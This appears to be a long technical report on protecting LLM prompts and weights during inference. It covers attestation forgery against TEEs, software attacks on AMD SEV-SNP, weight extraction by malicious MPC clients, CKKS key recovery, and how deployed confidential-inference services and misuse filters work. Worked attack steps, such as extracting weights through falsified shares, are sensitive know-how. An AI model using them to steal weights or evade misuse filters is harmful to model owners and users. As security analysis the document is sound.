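Chuang and colleagues forged the quote with a stolen Intel key and presented it with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. Both passed, so they could run a language model chat service with no TEE protection while its users received valid-looking attestations for both the CPU and the GPU. In the doctor's case, the notes would have gone to an ordinary server whose operator could read them.

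An attacker can also use a single forged quote to get the key that decrypts the weights if the model owner releases that key to any machine that passes attestation.

### Does physical access lie outside the threat model?

Intel says TEE.fail does not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The manufacturers claim protection against some physical attacks, such as reading the contents of a removed memory module, but, as Rezabek and colleagues explain, they exclude active tampering with the connection between processor and memory.

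In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects to manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks, because physical access is exactly what enclaves should protect against. The Confidential Computing Consortium also lists people with physical access among the parties that a TEE may have to keep out. Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on the attacker.

**A remote intruder** who has taken over the host's operating system cannot plug in a circuit board, so the exclusion of physical attacks matters little here. TEEs are most useful against this type of attacker. But an intruder with a stolen attestation key does not need to tamper with the user's own server. Someone could buy a server with a suitable processor, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine. A client that accepts a quote from any genuine Intel processor would not detect the impersonation.

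**A dishonest data centre employee** may have the necessary access. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their interposer takes minutes to install and the rest of the attack runs in software. The employee would also need control of the host's software, so a technician who can only open the racks would need an administrator's help. The operator can make this difficult with cameras, locked cabinets and separate roles, but the attestation quote contains no evidence that these safeguards exist.

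**The operator itself** controls the software, the building and the staff. The manufacturers' reply is weakest here, because many customers buy confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator, yet server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, a mismatch that Chuang and colleagues describe. The hardware still makes spying harder, since the operator has to tamper with machines instead of copying their memory with software. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from spying. That is plausible for a company with many customers, but much less so for an unknown firm renting out a few servers.

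A state can order an operator to give it access to the hardware, or intercept servers during delivery, as De Meulemeester and colleagues note. Reputation offers little protection against a secret order that the operator must obey. A state with power over the manufacturer could also demand a certificate for a machine that has no TEE, and the resulting quote would pass every check. Someone who needs protection from such a state can't rely on attestation alone.

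### Attacks by software alone

The manufacturers do accept responsibility for attacks by hostile host software. Researchers published several against AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026.

Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April, gives a malicious host full read and write access to protected virtual machines and lets it forge attestations. The attack interferes with memory routing while the server starts.

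Some of the same researchers published Mior, a separate flaw, in November. When an AMD server starts, its security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. Mior leaves part of that table uninitialised, so the hypervisor can change the protections later. The researchers read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They also made a malicious virtual machine attest as a harmless one. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card, all of which belong to the host that SEV-SNP is meant to keep out. The team tested only one processor, an AMD Zen 5, but considers the two previous generations potentially vulnerable.

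Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published the same week, reads data that a virtual machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. The team recovered a disk-encryption key, but had modified the test machine to pause at the right moment.

AMD dates its first fixes for the Skyfall and Mior attacks to August 12. It planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers then have to wait for a BIOS update from their server maker, so a particular cloud server may lack a fix that AMD has already published.

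Side channels can also reveal data without direct access to its plaintext. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertexts. AMD has since added a feature that hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but not from an interposer. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that memory addresses travel unencrypted and reveal which data a program uses. A language model in a CPU TEE looks up each token's vector at an address that depends on the token, so these addresses could expose parts of a prompt.

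### Tying attestation to known machines and public code

If the main danger is that an attacker has physical control of the machine, a client can demand evidence of its location. Rezabek and colleagues built a system that provides this on Google Cloud. Each server has a second security chip, a Trusted Platform Module, with a certificate from the cloud provider. The system compares this chip's record of the software that started on the server with the measurements in the TDX quote. A match indicates that the record and the quote came from the same machine in the provider's data centre.

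This defeats an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home. It also helps when a small company runs a chat service on rented cloud machines, because users no longer have to trust that company with the hardware. They still have to trust the cloud provider with it, as Rezabek and colleagues explicitly assume.

A stricter option is for the client to accept only individually listed processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend listing processors in places known to be secure, which makes a key stolen from any other processor useless. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its machines. Both measures depend on somebody knowing where the machines are and who can reach them, which the chip cannot attest.

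With a public software log, the operator can't give one user a special version of the software without leaving a public record. The operator publishes the fingerprint of every release in a log that nobody can secretly edit, and clients reject any fingerprint that isn't there. If the source code is public too, outsiders can inspect each release. But a log doesn't help against forged quotes, because the forger can copy the fingerprint of an approved release.

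### Updates and replacement keys

When a manufacturer fixes a firmware flaw, clients need to tell updated machines from old ones. For many of its fixes, AMD (2026) therefore lists the version values that should appear in an attestation. These values would be useless if an attacker who had broken the old firmware could steal the signing key and forge a report with a higher version number.

AMD prevents this by giving each firmware version a different key. The chip starts with a secret seed and repeatedly applies a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each part of the firmware has a version number from 0 to 255, and the key for a higher number takes fewer hashes. In a simplified example with one part, version 10 gets the value after 245 hashes and version 11 gets the value after 244. Version 11 can compute version 10's value with one more hash, but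 version 10 would have to reverse a hash to get version 11's.

The scheme works only if the original seed stays secret. Shen and Qin extracted it from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They loaded old, vulnerable firmware and exploited missing write protection in the part of the chip that stores permanent secrets. With the seed, they could compute the key for any firmware version, including future ones. An update cannot give a chip a new seed, so the practical remedy is to stop accepting chips whose seeds have been stolen.

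Intel's processor keys also depend on the firmware version, so a firmware update can replace a stolen key. After a TEE.fail attack, however, an update would help only if the attacker no longer had the machine, since the same weakness would expose the new key.

Clients also need to find out when a key can no longer be trusted. According to Unmitigated Risk's account of SGX.Fail, a 2022 study, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after the flaws became public.

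### What remains exposed after a repair

An attestation key signs quotes but does not encrypt prompts, so a thief cannot use it to decrypt past sessions. If the doctor's laptop and a genuine virtual machine agreed on a fresh key for last month's chat and then erased that key, the recording of the chat stays unreadable. Connections made after the theft are at risk until clients reject the stolen attestation key.

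If a service encrypts every prompt under one long-lasting key inside the TEE, anyone who extracts that key can decrypt all the traffic recorded under it. Similarly, anyone who steals Slalom's seed can unmask old inputs. Replacing the key or seed protects only later sessions. Software can largely avoid both risks by using new keys for each session and deleting them promptly.

An attacker who reads memory directly gets whatever is there at the time, such as current prompts, the KV cache and session keys. A patch prevents further reads, but the attacker keeps any data already copied. The loss of prompts may be limited to the sessions on one server during the attack. The weights are the same in every session and on every server, so one successful attack can expose them permanently. The owner can then restore secrecy only by replacing the model.

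## What cryptographic protocols ask the user to trust

A cryptographic protocol needs no trusted chip, but its security proof still assumes something about how the parties behave and which mathematical problems are hard. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 55 assume semi-honest parties, four withstand malicious ones, and three leave the assumption unclear. Forty-nine of the systems claim to protect both the input and the weights, but at least 42 of those do so only if every party follows the protocol.

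### A client that lies about its share

In the earlier Delphi example, the client holds (59, 33) after the linear layer and the server holds (55, 10). These shares add up to the layer's output, (17, 43), modulo 97. The client collects the garbled-circuit keys for its share by oblivious transfer, so the server can't see which keys the client takes. A malicious client can therefore take the keys for 60 instead of 59. Every number from 0 to 96 is a valid share, so the circuit runs normally and applies ReLU to 18 instead of 17.

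Suppose the next layer is the last and computes a single answer with the secret weights 2 and −1. The correct answer is 2·17 − 43 = −9. With the false share, the client gets 2·18 − 43 = −7, and the difference, 2, is the first weight. In a third query, the client takes the keys for 34 instead of 33 and gets 2·17 − 44 = −10. This is 1 less than the correct answer, so the second weight is −1.

The client can then work backwards through the network. If it sends the input (1, 0), the first layer outputs (2, 3). The client lowers its second share by 10, which makes the second value negative, so ReLU turns it into 0 and only the first value reaches the last layer. The answer is 2·2 = 4. The client already knows that the last layer's weight for that value is 2, so the top left entry of M must also be 2. Three more queries reveal the rest of M, so the client learns six weights in seven queries.

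ReLU hides negative values, but a malicious client can raise them first by adding a constant to its share. Extracting the weights of a last layer with 512 inputs would take about 513 queries, however many outputs it has, because each query reveals a whole column of weights. An honest client can also learn something about the weights from the answers, but it can choose only the network's input and can't adjust individual hidden values.

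*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra et al., 2021) presents an attack of this kind against several semi-honest protocols. The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only the model's answers, and it worked on much deeper networks. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta et al.), a successor to Muse, describes the result as extraction of the server's whole model.

Muse prevents the attack by authenticating the client's shares. In a simplified version, the server keeps two secret numbers, such as 7 and 20. If the client's share is 59, its tag is 7·59 + 20 = 433, which is 45 modulo 97. The client gets usable circuit keys only if its share and tag match. To pass off 60 as its share, it would need the tag 52, which it can only guess.

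Muse's online phase takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in a comparable semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. Most of the extra work falls in the offline phase, which was already the slower part of Delphi. SIMC reduced this work. On the networks used to test Muse, it was up to 11.4 times as fast as Muse and sent 23 to 29 times less data. These were small image networks, but the results suggest that a model owner need not accept the risk from dishonest clients to save time.

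### A server that garbles a different circuit

Muse still assumes a semi-honest server, so it doesn't protect the prompt from a malicious one. In the Delphi example, the server should garble a circuit that computes ReLU(17), subtracts the client's mask of 12 and outputs 5. A malicious server could instead garble a circuit that skips the subtraction and outputs 17. If it does the same for the second entry, it learns the layer's full output, (17, 43). It also knows M, so it can solve two equations in two unknowns to recover the client's input, (5, 7).

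That cheat would spoil the final answer, which might make the client suspicious, but a server can also cheat in a way that keeps the answer correct. The four encrypted rows of a gate should contain only two different keys, one for 0 and one for 1. If the server puts a different key in each row of an output gate, the key the client sends back also reveals the gate's two input bits, which can include a bit of the unmasked value. The client can't detect the extra keys because all keys look random.

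A server can also cheat to save money, for example by substituting a low-quality model. In *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the client mixes its own inputs with public samples whose correct answers it knows, and the server can't tell the two apart. Fusion ran the image network ResNet-50 over a long-distance connection in under nine minutes, slightly faster than the semi-honest protocol used for comparison. Such tests are a good defence against this substitution, but a test that checks only answers can't detect a circuit that leaks extra bits and still computes the right result.

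An intruder who replaces the server's program also counts as a malicious party, so most of these systems would not protect the doctor's notes from that intruder.

### Aramis: hardware trusted only for integrity

One way to stop parties from deviating is to run each party's program in a TEE. Chandran and Sharma (2019), in *CrypTFlow*, present a system that converts ordinary inference code into MPC protocols. Its component Aramis adds trusted hardware to a semi-honest protocol to make it secure against malicious parties:

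1. Each party runs its part of the protocol in a TEE, and attestation shows the others which program it is running.
2. The TEE signs every message that the program sends.
3. The other parties check each signature and stop if one is missing or wrong.

A client would have to change its program to submit 60 instead of 59, and the attestation would then no longer match. A server that garbled the wrong circuit would fail the same check.

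Slalom's enclave holds the user's input in plaintext, whereas each TEE in Aramis holds only what its own party may see anyway, such as one share of each secret. Aramis therefore relies on the hardware to run the right program and keep its signing key safe, but not to hide the user's data.

The signing key is still a weak point, because the physical attacks of 2025 extracted keys of this type. Someone who stole the key could sign false messages and deviate from the protocol unnoticed. Users would then have only the guarantees of the semi-honest protocol, which still protects them from parties that follow the rules. This failure is much milder than in Slalom, where the same break exposes the input immediately.

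CrypTFlow's semi-honest protocol took about 30 seconds for ResNet-50. The version with Aramis, which protects against malicious parties, took less than two minutes, or at most about four times as long. Both figures are for three servers, and Aramis can't stop those servers from exchanging data outside the protocol.

### Why one company cannot run both servers

Twelve of the audited systems use several servers or a helper, so they depend on certain parties not colluding. PUMA requires that no two of its three servers collude, and SIGMA requires that the dealer not collude with either of the two parties.

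Suppose one company runs both servers of a two-server system, in separate buildings. Both servers follow the protocol exactly and keep logs. An administrator with access to both logs can add the shares and recover the client's secret, even years after the session, and nothing in the network traffic would reveal it.

If one company runs both servers, only its own policy stops it from combining their logs, and the client could have trusted that policy without any cryptography. An intruder with the company's master password can collect both shares, and a court can obtain both with one order. Keeping the servers in separate buildings helps against someone who breaks into only one of them.

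Two independent companies are better than one company running both servers, but not if they rent their machines from the same cloud provider. The provider controls both hypervisors and can read both shares from memory unless the machines use TEEs. The strongest arrangement would have different owners, staff and hosting, preferably in different countries. A user can check some of this from public records, but no attestation can show that the two organisations don't exchange data.

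The doctor's clinic could run one of the servers itself. In a two-server system without a dealer, this prevents the servers from colluding to recover the clinic's data, because the clinic never gives its share away. In PUMA, the other two servers could still combine their shares. Delphi and BumbleBee avoid this risk because the client is always one of the two parties. This partly explains why people still develop two-party protocols, even though BumbleBee is much slower than PUMA.

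### Noise that reveals weights or keys

Homomorphic encryption (HE) hides a message by combining it with a secret key and a little random noise. In a toy version modulo 97, the key is s = 5. To encrypt 30, the client picks a random number a = 20 and a small noise value e = 2, and computes

b = 30 + 2 − 20·5 = −68,

which is 29 modulo 97. The ciphertext is the pair (20, 29). To decrypt it, the client computes b + a·s = 29 + 100 = 129, or 32 modulo 97, which is the message plus the noise.

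The noise can reveal the server's weights. Suppose a client sends two ciphertexts with noise values of 1 and 3, and the server multiplies them by its weights 2 and 4 and adds the results. The noise becomes 2·1 + 4·3 = 14. Schemes for exact arithmetic, such as Gazelle's, store the message and the noise in different digits, so a client with the key can read both. Gazelle's server adds a random vector before returning the result, but this hides only the message, so the client learns one equation about the weights. A malicious client could choose noise values of 1 and 100, find 402 in the result and work out both weights.

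A scheme that prevents such leaks has circuit privacy, which Juvekar and colleagues call function privacy and list as a requirement. Mishra and colleagues report that Gazelle lacks it. The server usually prevents the leaks by adding enough random noise to hide the noise left by its computation. This requires larger encryption parameters, which slow every operation.

CKKS has a different problem. It stores the message and the noise in the same digits, so the client can't remove the noise completely and treats it like a rounding error. In the toy example, the client gets 32 instead of 30. If it tells the server this result, the server knows that 29 + 20·s = 32, so 20·s = 3 modulo 97. The only solution is s = 5, the secret key, and the server can now decrypt everything the client has sent under it. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published this attack on CKKS in 2021.

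An exact scheme would round 32 to 30 before anyone saw it. The server would then know only that 20·s is close to 1, and approximate relations like this are not enough to find the key in a real scheme with thousands of unknown numbers.

The attack works only if the decrypted numbers leave the client, so a doctor who reads the summary and keeps it private is safe from it. A hospital that decrypts a risk score and sends the exact number back to the model's owner is vulnerable unless it first adds enough fresh noise to hide the original noise. Generated text reveals much less than raw scores, because it shows only which word had the highest score at each step.

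A malicious server could learn the key without the original noise. It could ignore the client's input and return the ciphertext (1, 0), which decrypts to 0 + 1·s = 5. If the client reported this result, it would reveal the key. Adding a little noise would not reliably prevent this, because the server could return a larger multiple, such as (10, 0), to make the key stand out from the noise.

### The lattice problems behind the encryption

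An attacker who sees the ciphertext (20, 29) doesn't know the message, the noise or the key, but with a single-number key could try all 97 possibilities. Real keys consist of thousands of numbers, and each ciphertext provides equations that are only approximately true. Finding the key from many such equations is called the learning with errors problem, or LWE. Ordinary linear algebra would solve it if the equations had no errors, but because they do, the best known methods treat it as a search for a particular point in a lattice, a regular grid with very many dimensions.

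The HE schemes used for private inference rely on a structured version of LWE called Ring-LWE. It reuses one list of n random numbers, shifted and with some signs changed, to produce n equations. This structure saves a lot of space and computing time and gives ciphertexts their slots, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does so. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, including some versions of Ring-LWE. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of cryptographers, several of whom received the results two weeks before publication. It gives the running time as roughly

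n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the size of each structured block, called the degree, k is the number of blocks, called the rank, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this grows far more slowly than an exponential function of n.

Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the attack is still impractical. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging keys. Older attacks on ML-KEM require far less computation, and even those are infeasible. NIST (2026), the agency that publishes the standard, assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

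### Does the attack reach homomorphic encryption?

These assessments concern ML-KEM and related standards, which use very different settings from HE:

| | ML-KEM | CKKS for a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Degree n | 256 | 65,536 for a ciphertext with 32,768 slots |
| Rank k | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Modulus | 3,329 | Typically a number with hundreds of digits |

Two of these differences look unfavourable for HE. CIRG points out that the new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and raises k to become more secure, whereas CKKS uses a very large n. The algorithm's cost is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, according to an update from Aaronson quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), so CKKS, with a rank of 1, gets the least protection from this.

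However, the formula can't settle the question because it leaves out the constants. If the constants were all 1, the logarithms were base 2 and the rank had no effect, the cost for n = 256 would be 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ operations, whereas CIRG's estimate for ML-KEM is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the same assumptions, the cost for n = 65,536 would be 2²⁵⁶, which is equally uninformative about the real cost.

Doubling the ring dimension n from 32,768 to 65,536 would raise the simplified estimate of the quantum algorithm's work from 2²²⁵ to 2²⁵⁶, whereas the exponent would double under an attack that is exponential in n. Long HE computations need a large modulus, which weakens the encryption, and designers use large rings partly to compensate. Against this quantum algorithm, enlarging the ring may restore much less security than they expected.

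Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, stresses that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. CIRG also says the algorithm covers only some versions of Ring-LWE. It is therefore still unknown whether the algorithm covers the versions used by CKKS, and whether it would need less computation there than existing attacks. Nobody has shown a practical attack on HE, and this one would need a large quantum computer. But the estimates for ML-KEM don't prove that HE is equally safe.

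*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a document ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, derives a separate attack on Ring-LWE that needs no quantum computer. The attack assumes a theorem from other recent preprints, and its main version requires keys made only of zeros and ones. Its running time grows more slowly than an exponential function of n if the errors are small enough, but the constants are so large that the document gives no size at which the attack would beat existing ones.

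If structured lattices did become unsafe, HE would be harder to repair than ordinary encrypted connections. CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematical problems so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids work for exchanging a key but not for a prompt that the server must compute on, because the server would first have to remove the second layer of encryption. Unstructured lattices are another option, and Anthropic found no better attack on them, but HE would lose the compact ciphertexts and slots that its speed depends on.

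### Ciphertexts that someone records today

An attacker can save encrypted data during a session and break the encryption later. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect data for this purpose, according to *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). With HE, the operator doesn't have to intercept anything, because the client sends it the encrypted prompt. A medical history can stay sensitive for decades, and replacing the encryption scheme in 2035 would not protect a ciphertext that the operator saved in 2026.

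An attacker who records the traffic and breaks the encryption later would learn less about the weights than about the client's inputs. In most two-party systems, the server keeps the weights in plaintext and never sends them, so the recording contains the inputs and results but only indirect traces of the weights. Additive secret shares also stay secure longer than ciphertexts if they are truly random, because no future computer can recover a secret from one share. But many systems generate their shares from short seeds and send them over ordinary encrypted connections, so an attacker who records both connections could still benefit from a later break.

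Trusted hardware doesn't avoid the problem, because the prompt travels to the TEE over an encrypted connection. Valsorda infers from the agency's advisory that the 256-bit elliptic curves used in many such connections are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while ML-KEM is still sound. A recorded session whose key exchange relied only on such a curve may therefore be at greater risk than a CKKS ciphertext. A TEE operator can switch to ML-KEM for future sessions without changing how the model runs.

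## Which approach can protect the prompts and weights of frontier models

Several large companies now run language models inside TEEs so that their own staff cannot read users' prompts. At least one of these models reportedly has more than a trillion parameters. None of these services uses MPC or FHE to run the model. Hiding prompts does not necessarily protect the weights, which a service may still store in plaintext on its disks.

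### Services that hide prompts from their operators

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, and at first ran it only on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the service's extension to Google's data centres in 2026, using NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. According to The Next Web, the rebuilt Siri runs there on a 1.2-trillion-parameter model based on Google's Gemini. That is about 90 times the size of the largest dense model anyone has run under conventional cryptographic protection.

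Google launched a similar system, Private AI Compute, for its own products. Its early uses on Pixel phones include Magic Cue suggestions and Recorder app summaries, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. Meta's Private Processing summarises unread WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for new ones. It also runs Incognito Chat, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

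The companies that sell frontier models to businesses have made less progress. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026. Anthropic published a design for confidential inference with Pattern Labs in 2025. It is now rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which covers the storage of customers' prompts and doesn't claim to hide them from Anthropic's servers while the model runs. Cohere has added encrypted inference to its Model Vault service. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish all the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

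| Service | Protected hardware | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs | In use since 2024; Apple planned to phase in full protection on Google Cloud during summer 2026 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD confidential virtual machines and Google's own AI chips | In use since November 2025 |
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA H100s | In use in WhatsApp |
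| OpenAI's Private Inference | Isolated hardware with attestation | Pilot with a few business customers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | None required for running the model; customers can store the records | Phased introduction from autumn 2026 |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | TEE | Announced in September 2026 |

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption (HE) was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. No provider is known to have put a large language model into service under HE or MPC since then. However, HE is in everyday use for database lookups, which take far less computation than one pass through a transformer. iPhones identify unknown callers and recognise landmarks in photos by sending an encrypted query to a server, which searches a database without learning what the user is looking for. Microsoft's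 Edge browser uses HE to compare saved passwords with lists of stolen ones.

### How the services limit tampering

An operator that has tampered with one server would want to send a particular person's prompts there. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains how its system makes this difficult. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves only that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app. It then sends the encrypted request through a relay run by another company, which can't read the request and hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Meta's load balancer therefore can't choose a server based on who the user is, and an attacker who controls one server gets only the prompts that happen to arrive there. Google uses a similar relay, and Apple has the same goal.

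Stolen attestation keys require a different defence, because they let a fake server outside the data centre present a forged quote. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestation from the chips of at least two independent manufacturers. Chuang and colleagues' forgery, which used a single Intel key, should fail against such a system. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised servers, so a key from somebody else's AMD machine should not be enough to impersonate one.

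Users have to trust Google more. Its AI chips, called TPUs, have no standard TEE, and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes their protection only as comparable to that of a TEE. Google checks the servers' attestations against its own internal reference values and gives approved servers a secret key. Phones connect only to servers that can prove they have this key. Google also publishes fingerprints of its software and commissioned an outside audit, but when the service launched, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. Since Google makes the TPU, runs the data centre and owns the model, no independent manufacturer vouches for the part of the system that runs the model.

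Meta acknowledges that the H100 GPUs it uses do not encrypt their memory or their NVLink traffic to other GPUs. To protect the NVLink traffic, Meta relies partly on the speed of the connection and partly on the fact that nobody sells equipment for listening in on it. The second protection may not last, since Chuang and colleagues used cheap second-hand parts to build equipment for listening in on DDR5 memory.

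### Break-ins through software and settings

Attackers don't always need to break the chip's security. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches at smaller providers that use TEEs. Phala had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. OpenRouter, which distributes requests among many providers, had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and then stopped.

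At NEAR AI, the weakness was inside the TEE. The serving program SGLang has an administrative function for updating weights, which can execute incoming data as code. NEAR AI had not set the password that should protect this function, and a bug in its own proxy let an outside request reach it. An attacker could then run malicious code inside the TEE. Attestation did not prevent this because the machine was running the approved software, which contained the flaw.

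Miller also reports a flaw in the encrypted chat of Venice, which resells other providers' models. The user's app sends the key for encrypting the answer in an unprotected part of the message. Venice's server could replace it with its own key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews had missed the flaw, although the code was public.

### Misuse filters inside a TEE

Providers of powerful models want to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is difficult if they can't read prompts. A TEE allows a compromise in which a filter runs beside the model and reads the prompt in plaintext, but only the filter's verdict leaves the protected environment.

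The services differ in who receives the verdict. Meta hides it even from itself, and also conceals the amount of traffic between its main program and its classifiers, since a change in traffic could reveal that a classifier had flagged a message. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its Private Safety Processing system shows staff the category and severity of an alert but not the prompt. Anthropic's new safeguards can send flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. That suits a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, but it is a weaker safeguard if the bank itself is misusing the model.

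A filter that sees one prompt at a time can miss an attack spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason the company began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model. Under the new system, customers can store these records in their own cloud accounts and encrypt them with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse them. OpenAI is developing a similar option in which it stores the records but only the customer holds the keys.

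A TEE could make such arrangements easier to verify, because it could decrypt the stored records, compare them and release only an alert. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. For instance, if a customer disputes an alert, OpenAI can't look at the prompt unless the customer shares it.

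Alerts also reveal something about the prompt. With 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert has 100 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information, which is very little for a long document. But a provider that could freely change the filter might make it flag every mention of a particular patient, so users need assurance about the filter's rules as well as the serving software. Meta records the thresholds for its checks in an outside log, which makes it hard to secretly apply special rules to one user. But it keeps its models private, so outsiders can't inspect everything the classifiers detect.

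### Why the server cannot read an encrypted verdict

Suppose a server runs a misuse classifier on a prompt encrypted with CKKS, and the score is 0.93. The server holds only an encryption of 0.93 under the client's key. An encryption of 0.02 would look just as random, so the server can't use the score to decide whether to refuse.

The server could ask the client to decrypt the score and report it, but a client planning an attack would report a low score, such as 0.02. An honest client also has reason to refuse, because it can't tell whether the server has sent the classifier's score or some number taken from the prompt, and because reporting exact CKKS decryption results can expose the secret key.

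The server can still apply the filter without reading its result. The classifier can output an encrypted 1 for acceptable prompts and an encrypted 0 for forbidden ones, and the server can then multiply every number in the encrypted answer by this value. A user who sent a forbidden prompt would decrypt only zeros. However, the provider wouldn't know this had happened and couldn't suspend the account, and the user could keep rewording the request until one version got through.

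MPC is more flexible, since the parties can agree to reveal only the verdict to the server. Several independent servers could combine their shares of the verdict and keep the prompt secret. With only a client and a server, a dishonest client could alter its share of the verdict unless the protocol authenticates shares, as Muse does. In either case, the filter would have to run under MPC, which would add to an already long wait. Searching weeks of earlier prompts for patterns would take far longer.

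### The client and the weights

In an ordinary hosted service, the client never receives the weights. A Delphi-type protocol gives the client a share of each layer's result and some of the computation, which creates new ways for a dishonest client to extract the weights. Preventing this requires checks like those in Muse. These checks only restore the protection for the weights that an ordinary service already provides, but the protocol also keeps the user's prompt secret.

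When a company installs its model on a customer's premises, the customer owns the hardware and can tamper with it for months. A TEE still prevents the customer's staff from copying the weights with ordinary software, but physical attacks are a much greater danger than in a well-guarded data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such installations as one use of confidential inference, along with running models at cloud companies and on machines closer to users.

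### The plaintext copy on the server

In the earlier example, Delphi's server multiplies the masked input (82, 74) by M to get (44, 57). This requires the actual values in M, whose rows are (2, 1) and (3, 4). A real server keeps billions of such weights in ordinary memory and on disk, where an administrator, or an intruder with administrator rights, can copy them.

Delphi's security proof doesn't require hiding the weights from the server, because the protocol treats the server and the model owner as one party. But if a developer runs the protocol on a rented machine, the cloud operator can read the weights too. Gazelle, BumbleBee and Themis (which runs Llama under FHE) have the same limitation. A laboratory that replaced its ordinary service with any of these systems would make its users' prompts safer, but its weights would be no harder to steal from the server.

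Slalom doesn't solve the problem either, because its GPU needs M in plaintext and the host that loads M into the GPU can save a copy.

Of these designs, only confidential GPUs can hide the weights from the machine's operator. The owner uploads encrypted weights, and a key-release service provides the key only to a TEE that passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the developer of an application built on the model should have neither the key nor unencrypted weights, and that the supplier of the confidential computing software should not have the key unless it also runs the release service. Whoever sets the release policy could change it so that the service gives the key to a program that copies the weights.

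### Disguising weights on an untrusted GPU

It may seem that an enclave could mask the weights as it masks the input, by giving the GPU M + A instead of M, where A is a random matrix. The GPU would then return

(M + A)(x + r) = Mx + Mr + A(x + r).

The enclave can compute Mr in advance, but the last term depends on the input. After the input arrives, the enclave would have to multiply the full matrix A by x + r, which takes exactly as many multiplications as the product it was meant to offload to the GPU.

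Designers have therefore tried disguises that are easier to undo, such as shuffling the columns of M and multiplying each row by a secret number. In ordinary arithmetic, swapping the columns and multiplying the rows by 5 and 2 turns (2, 1) and (3, 4) into (5, 10) and (8, 6). The enclave can reverse this with a few swaps and divisions. But one entry in the first row is still twice the other, and the entries in the second row still have a ratio of 4 to 3. If the company built its model by adjusting a public one, an attacker can look for rows with similar ratios in the public model and work out the shuffle.

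A secret matrix full of random numbers would hide these patterns better, but the enclave would again need a full matrix product to undo it. This explains why Wang, Guan and colleagues found that the schemes were either secure or fast, but not both.

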